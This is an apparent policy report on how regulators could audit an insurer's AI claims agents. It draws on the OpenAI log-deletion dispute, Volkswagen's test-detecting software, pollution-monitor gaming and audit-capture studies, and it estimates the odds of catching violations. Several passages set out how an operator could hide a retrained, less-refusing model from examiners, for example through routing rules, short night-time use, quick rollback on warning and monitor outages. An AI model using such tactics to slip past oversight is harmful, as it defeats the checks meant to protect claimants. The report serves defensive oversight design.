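In July 2026 the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that some deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying, and to instruct the jury accordingly. They rely on both parts of Rule 37(e), including the one that requires intent.

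These are allegations, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the wider dispute. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, a decision on issues that don't need a trial.

The argument over compression also matters for an AI workforce, because an insurer could keep every prompt and still obstruct an examiner by storing the prompts in a form that takes months to search. A retention rule should therefore specify how quickly the operator must be able to search its records.

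### Deleted training data

The case also involves two training datasets of pirated books, called Books1 and Books2, that OpenAI deleted in 2022, before any of the lawsuits. Briefly's *NYC judge* quotes Wang as writing that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset.

OpenAI first said that it had deleted the books because it no longer used them, but later treated its reasons as confidential legal advice. Wang ordered it to hand over its messages with its lawyers. At a January 2026 hearing, Stein said that the changing position was "not a good look" but that the messages might still be protected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* reports that the court ruled in OpenAI's favour on 6 February. The publishers said in their July motion that a group of authors planned to seek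 sanctions over the lost book data.

An insurer could similarly ask its lawyers before deleting its training examples and then keep their advice secret. It couldn't withhold the examples themselves this way, and US courts don't protect legal advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud.

These rulings don't settle whether a company must keep old weights or checkpoints, the copies that engineers save during training. Rule 37(e) covers electronically stored information in general, so it should cover the weights of a model that is relevant to an expected lawsuit. A judge would also consider the cost and burden of keeping them.

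Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. If such an order covered a model that another agency was investigating, someone would first have to give a copy to a trusted party.

### The cost of keeping old models

The insurer couldn't reasonably claim that storage was too expensive. A full copy of its model takes up 140 gigabytes, and Amazon has long charged about $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard storage in the US. The last row of the table uses the earlier assumption of 500,000 tokens per agent per day, at about four bytes per token.

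| What the insurer keeps | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy of the weights | 140 GB | $3.22 |
| One adapter | 0.4 GB | About 1 cent |
| A year of weekly full copies | 7,280 GB | $167 |
| A year of weekly adapters | 21 GB | 48 cents |
| Six months of the agents' prompts and answers | About 740 GB | $17 |

Keeping one full copy for ten years would cost about $386. Archive storage costs less than a tenth as much, but retrieving files from it can take hours. Staff would also have to label the copies and check that they still worked, which would probably cost more than the storage.

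Privacy is a stronger objection. The longer the insurer keeps claimants' details in stored prompts and weights, the more chances a hacker or a curious employee has to see them. The law also sometimes requires deletion. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that uses sensitive personal data to correct bias in a high-risk system must delete that data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The insurer could keep the hash of a deleted training file, but the hash would be useful only if somebody else still had the file.

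The risk of theft depends on the model. Nobody needs to steal the insurer's approved version, because anyone can download it. The retrained version is more sensitive because it might reveal claimants' details and no longer refuses some requests. If a developer's model is secret, every extra copy gives thieves another target. But an archived copy is easier to protect than a model in daily use, since it can stay encrypted and offline.

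The insurer could deposit an encrypted copy of each version with a storage company and give the key to the regulator. The storage company couldn't read the copy, and the insurer couldn't delete it. The regulator would need a court's permission to open it, and would check its hash against the change record. To confirm that the deposited model was the one in use, the regulator would also have to compare that hash with an attestation or with the files on the insurer's servers during a surprise visit.

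### Reference copies held by developers

Some developers keep old models for their own reasons. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of future models it uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. *Claude's Constitution* repeats the promise but allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. Anthropic's reasons included the value of old models for research and the possibility that models have welfare or preferences that matter, but it didn't present the commitment as a way to audit its customers.

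Even so, the copies could be very useful to an auditor. Suppose an operator used a Claude model in 2026, and a court had to decide in 2029 whether the agents' answers had come from that model. Even if Anthropic had retired the model by then, it could still run the preserved weights, replay the stored requests, and measure how often the model refused similar orders.

The weights alone wouldn't recreate the whole system, because the prompts, filters and other settings from 2026 might be gone. The commitment also doesn't give regulators or courts access to the weights, so an auditor would need Anthropic's cooperation or a legal order. If Anthropic were under suspicion, the auditor would also need a hash of the weights that someone outside the company had recorded when the model was released.

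The examiner at the insurer wouldn't need a developer's archive to find the approved open-weight model. But no developer would have the version that the insurer trained on 10 March, so it would survive only if the insurer, or whoever kept the insurer's backups, still had a copy.

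## Single inspections and continuous checking

Preserved records help only if somebody looks at them, and many regulators look only once or a few times a year. A point-in-time audit describes a system only on the days the auditors examined it. Continuous assurance means checking all the time, so the verifier notices changes as they happen. Car makers, factories and local governments have faced both kinds of checking for decades, and researchers have measured how they behave when they know a check is coming.

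### How Volkswagen's cars recognized a test

Regulators traditionally test a car's emissions in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The main US city test takes about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Anyone who knows the pattern can program a car to pollute less during the test.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The ICCT says it wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real use. The engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California (Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna, 2014). According to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, they also drove one car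 nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways.

Two of the cars were Volkswagen models that had passed the official laboratory test. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the road test was not causing the high readings. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the project's funding at about $69,000.

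The road tests showed a gap but not the reason for it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. An examiner who found that the insurer's agents backdated claims in covert tests but not in open ones would likewise not know the reason. But the results would justify hard questions, and the power to withhold approval would help to get them answered.

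### What the archived software proved

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the cars recognized a test. When the engine started, its computer switched to a clean mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. It then tracked the car's distance over time and compared this with pairs of curves that closely bracketed the official tests. Once the distance fell outside every pair, the computer stopped treating the drive as a test and weakened some of the emission controls.

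Some versions of the software also monitored the steering wheel. A car being tested on rollers is kept straight, so the software treated a turn of more than 20 degrees for about a second as a sign that the car wasn't being tested. An ordinary fault wouldn't produce this behaviour, so the software was much better evidence of intent than the exhaust readings.

The researchers wrote a program to search for the same logic in 963 copies of engine software. It successfully analysed 924 of them, in under two minutes each on average, and found the test detector in 406. Many copies came from a website where Volkswagen supplied official updates to repair shops, and others came from enthusiasts who modify their cars. Four copies with the steering check appeared to date from December 2014, which suggests that somebody improved the detector while California was already investigating.

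The insurer's examiner probably couldn't repeat this. Volkswagen had distributed its software to repair shops and put it in every car it sold, but the insurer's retrained weights may exist only on its own servers. Weights also contain no readable instruction like the one about the steering wheel. Routing rules are ordinary code, though, so an examiner with old copies could search them for anything that sent particular staff, accounts or requests to a different model.

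The detector also treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. A mistake only made the car's emissions lower than Volkswagen wanted. Uber's Greyball did the opposite and singled out suspected officials. An insurer could copy Volkswagen's design by sending every request to the approved model except those from a short list of trusted managers. A covert tester with a new staff account would then never reach the retrained model, however convincing the request. To find it, the regulator would need a cooperating manager or access to the routing code.

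Volkswagen employees destroyed other evidence. According to Burr & Forman's *VW's $4.3BN Plea to Obstruction for Botched Litigation Hold*, a company lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was imminent and recommended that they check what they had. Several took this as a hint to destroy files, and at least 40 people did so. FindLaw reports that thousands of documents were deleted. Volkswagen discovered the deletions, reported them and recovered some of the files. One of the company's three felony convictions was for obstruction of justice over the destroyed documents, according to the US Department of Justice. The engine software survived because so many people outside the company had copies.

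### Cleaner air on the days that count

Volkswagen had to build a detector to recognize tests because its cars had no schedule of test dates. Many US cities, however, know in advance when the government will measure their air, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some monitoring sites measure particle pollution only every sixth day and publishes the calendar ahead of time.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare pollution on monitored days with the other five at 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Because the six-day cycle falls on every day of the week, weekends and weather shouldn't make monitored days any cleaner. Yet the satellite detected about 1.6% less particle pollution on those days. The gap was more than 7% when pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual legal standard, and there was no gap when it had been far below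 the standard.

Several comparisons suggest that the schedule caused the gap. Sites that measured every day had no gap, and neither did sites that tracked pollutants with no legal limit. After a site closed, pollution there no longer differed between the days it would have measured and other days. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less, so local officials may have helped make those days cleaner.

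The average gap of 1.6% is small, probably because a city can't shut down its traffic and factories for a day. An insurer, by contrast, can switch off a retrained model completely. The rise to 7% is also a warning for AI regulators, because it suggests that cheating is worst when the inspected party has the most to lose.

At sites that measured every third day, the average gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Zou still found signs of gaming at some of these sites, so the schedule made cheating harder but did not rule it out. Running a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurements, so the government would have paid about twice as much for six times as many readings.

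Local officials can also stop the monitor. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether more than 1,300 US air monitors tended to shut down when local governments forecast bad air. It found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator of AI agents should also be suspicious of gaps in the data, particularly if the insurer's monitoring fails on nights when many claims are overdue.

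### Who chooses and pays the auditor

More frequent checks don't help if the checker records the wrong result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting plants have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. The plants choose and pay the auditors, who therefore have a reason to please them. Before the experiment, plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

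Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
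3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal standard. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 6%. The same audit firms often worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

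Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. For example, random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the work, and repeat visits would do less if auditors still needed the plants to rehire them.

These findings should apply to AI audits more directly than most evidence from pollution control, because they concern the auditor's income rather than what the auditor measures. If the insurer chose its AI auditor every year, the auditor would have a reason to test only what the insurer wanted tested. A regulator could collect a fee from insurers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat one in five tests. The second team would need to test the same version of the agents, since a difference in results might otherwise come from an update between the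 two visits.

### Monitors that report in real time

In China, local governments used to collect air-pollution data and send them to the central government, which judged local officials partly by the results. Officials could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. From 2012 the central government connected the monitors to a national system that published readings every hour.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and after the switch at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particle pollution, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. Satellite measurements did not jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier. The equipment that measured PM10 hadn't changed either, but its readings now went straight to the central government, which could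 compare neighbouring stations and investigate odd results.

The extent of underreporting varied widely between cities. Greenstone and colleagues could analyse 74 cities separately and found clear signs of underreporting in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

Local governments still operated the automated stations, and some officials sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid directly so that no city could pick its own monitor.

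Cities found another way to influence the firms, by awarding them other contracts. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that after the change, the probability that a city had given such a contract to the firm running its own stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Following these contracts, reported pollution fell but pollution measured by satellite didn't. Inspectors also took less action against factories within 15 kilometres of a station over air pollution. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in cities with such contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement the reform had brought.

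The central government selected the monitors and paid them from central funds, which resembled part of the Gujarat experiment. But the firms could also sell other services to the cities they monitored. If an outside company monitored the insurer's agents, the regulator should therefore bar that company and its affiliates from selling the insurer anything else. Fisman and colleagues suggest that such a ban might have discouraged Chinese firms from bidding. The same could happen with AI monitoring, because few companies have the necessary skills.

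### What is different about AI

An organization can quickly change which AI model it runs. In the invented change record described earlier, the duty manager could restore the old weights within 30 minutes. A factory may need hours to reduce its emissions, and Volkswagen could not have changed the software in half a million cars overnight. But a regulator can also check a model far more often than it can send an engineer to a factory. With attestation, a server could answer a fresh challenge every minute.

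A check of the weights is also more exact than a pollution reading. The hash of an unchanged file never varies, whereas pollution readings change with the wind, so a small unexplained rise may mean nothing. But a pollution reading measures the harm itself, while a hash shows only whether the insurer is using the approved file.

The most important difference may be that nothing like a satellite records what every agent does inside an insurer. Zou, Greenstone and Fisman could all compare official readings with a measurement that local officials didn't control. The closest substitutes at an insurer are covert tests and records held by outsiders, such as claimants' postmarked letters. These cover only part of the insurer's work, but the insurer can't make the results look better by interfering with a sensor.

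### The odds of a surprise visit

Suppose the regulator makes surprise visits at random, four a year on average, and the insurer uses the retrained model for 194 days. The expected number of visits in that time is 4 × 194/365, or about 2.13. The chance of no visit is e^−2.13, or about 12%, so the chance of at least one is about 88%.

A visit doesn't always expose the change. If each visit does so half the time, the expected number of successful visits is 1.06, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−1.06, or about 65%. The general formula is:

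chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*rqt*)

Here *r* is the average number of visits a year, *q* is the chance that a visit exposes the change, and *t* is the length of the violation in years. *q* is one half throughout the table.

| Length of the violation | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 7 days | 4% | 11% | 39% |
| 30 days | 15% | 39% | 88% |
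| 194 days | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Occasional visits can therefore catch a long violation but will usually miss a short one. Backdating is particularly easy to confine to short periods because the work can be delayed. The insurer could save up its late claims and load the retrained model for one night a month, and inspectors who came only during office hours would never find it running.

The formula assumes that visits succeed or fail independently. If the examiners always use the same test and it never triggers the hidden behaviour, more visits won't help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test works every time and a 50% chance that it never works. The chance of detection over 194 days is then half of 88%, or 44%, and even daily visits couldn't raise it above 50%. Examiners should therefore vary their tests as well as their visit dates.

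They also face a trade-off over how random to make the dates. One surprise visit each quarter would guarantee at least one during the 194 days, because these include all of April, May and June. But an insurer visited on 3 April would know that no other visit was due until July. With fully random dates, the insurer could not use past visits to predict the next one. However, there would be a 12% chance of no visit during the 194 days.

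Advance notice can make either schedule ineffective. With 30 minutes' warning, perhaps from a letter, a leak or a long wait at reception, the insurer can restore the approved model, and the chance of finding the retrained one running falls close to zero. If the insurer learned in advance of nine visits in ten, the chance of detection over 194 days would fall from 65% to about 10%. The examiner could still look for the restart in the server logs, but the insurer would have had time to prepare an explanation.

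A surprise inspection of an AI system should therefore begin remotely. The examiner could demand a fresh attestation from every declared server before entering the building, then go straight to the machines to copy the files and logs.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. They wrote it for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the differences between the levels also matter for operators. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that large investments begin soon.

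| AI Assurance Level | What auditors can see | What they do | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Several versions of the model through an ordinary connection; some internal information | Private tests and interviews over a few weeks or months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and computing use | Repeat the company's own tests; check that the audited model matches the deployed one | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
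| 3: high | Every model, the training data and relevant internal messages | Monitor behaviour, deployments and computing use for years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs; the whole organization, through several independent teams | Verify hardware, take some chips apart, inspect at short notice, reward whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

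At level 1, auditors largely trust what the company tells them. The insurer could give them the approved model and use the retrained one elsewhere. At level 2, they would compare the two models with statistical tests, which should catch careless changes. But they would still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the parts they sample are typical.

Auditors could detect most concealment at level 3, but Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 3 finding covers only training runs above an agreed size. The insurer's training took about three hours on one chip, so it could easily fall below that size. Level 4 is the only level whose description includes small hidden training runs and "shadow systems with safeguards removed" among the things an audit could detect. In January 2026 the proposal described level 4 as infeasible and level 3 as very difficult at best.

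By then, a few assessments had reached level 1. OpenMined, an organization that develops privacy software, had worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on evaluations that used secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets. These evaluations involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

Level 4 is so demanding partly because it covers everything a large AI developer does. An insurance regulator has a narrower question to answer. Using attestation for only the claims agents, along with the separately held claims database suggested earlier, would fall short of level 4 but could stop a hidden model from changing claim files directly.

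### When a certificate should expire

Brundage and colleagues warn about "configuration drift", in which a company changes the system it uses while the audit remains accurate about the system the auditors tested. They argue that an audit certificate should list the conditions it depends on, and that auditors should downgrade or review the certificate when one of those conditions changes.

For the insurer's agents, those conditions would be the entries in the manifest. The hash of the weights would have stopped matching on 10 March, and the certificate would have lapsed that day. The regulator would still have to decide which changes matter. The proposal notes that experts haven't agreed on this for AI, whereas financial auditors have long had thresholds for what counts as a material error.

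A thorough review of the insurer's governance once a year may be enough, but a new model or a serious incident should prompt its own review, and the components in the manifest need automatic checks. Continuous checking would replace only part of an annual audit. It could show that the files hadn't changed since the last refusal test, but somebody would still have to design that test and judge the results.

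### The price of checking every minute

Continuous checking should need little computing power. A hardware signature takes only milliseconds, so a server could produce one every minute. Hashing the insurer's weights is slower, so the server would do that when it loads the model and perhaps once a night. Most of the money would go to setting up the system and paying people to investigate alarms.

Those alarms could become a burden. Checking ten servers at the insurer every minute would take about 5.3 million checks a year. If one check in 100,000 failed because of a network fault or an expired certificate, the regulator would get about one false alarm a week. One person could handle that, but a regulator with 500 such insurers would get about 72 a day. Raising an alarm only after three failures in a row would prevent most false alarms from brief faults and delay detection by only a few minutes.

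Legitimate updates would cause more trouble. An insurer that made 400 changes a year would set off more than one alarm a day unless it registered each new manifest first. If the regulator routinely approved new manifests, the insurer could slip the retrained model in among them. The regulator could accept small changes automatically but require a new refusal test whenever the weights, system prompt, filters, tools or routing change. That would slow urgent repairs, so the insurer should always be free to return to the last approved version.

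A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If managers wanted 2,000 false dates a year, 2,000 agents could enter them all within minutes during one outage. The safest rule is for the claims database to reject changes from the agents whenever the monitor is down. This would also delay honest claims, so the insurer would need human staff who could take over.

Privacy depends on what the monitor collects. A stream of hashes reveals when the insurer changes its agents but nothing about its customers. Monitoring behaviour is more intrusive, because a person or program has to read prompts that may contain medical details. At level 3, auditors would also have continuous access to staff messages about safety. A regulator could start with hashes and demand the prompts only after an alarm or a failed covert test. It would then learn less about agents that behave badly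 while running the approved files, so it would have a reason to keep testing them.

As the Chinese contracts show, the regulator also has to check the monitor. An AI regulator could compare a monitoring company's reports with covert tests that the company doesn't know about. If the company reported that the approved model was running on a day when the agents backdated a test file, either the approved model itself had failed or the monitor had missed something. A trusted copy of the model could help establish which. The regulator could then send a different company to inspect the servers.
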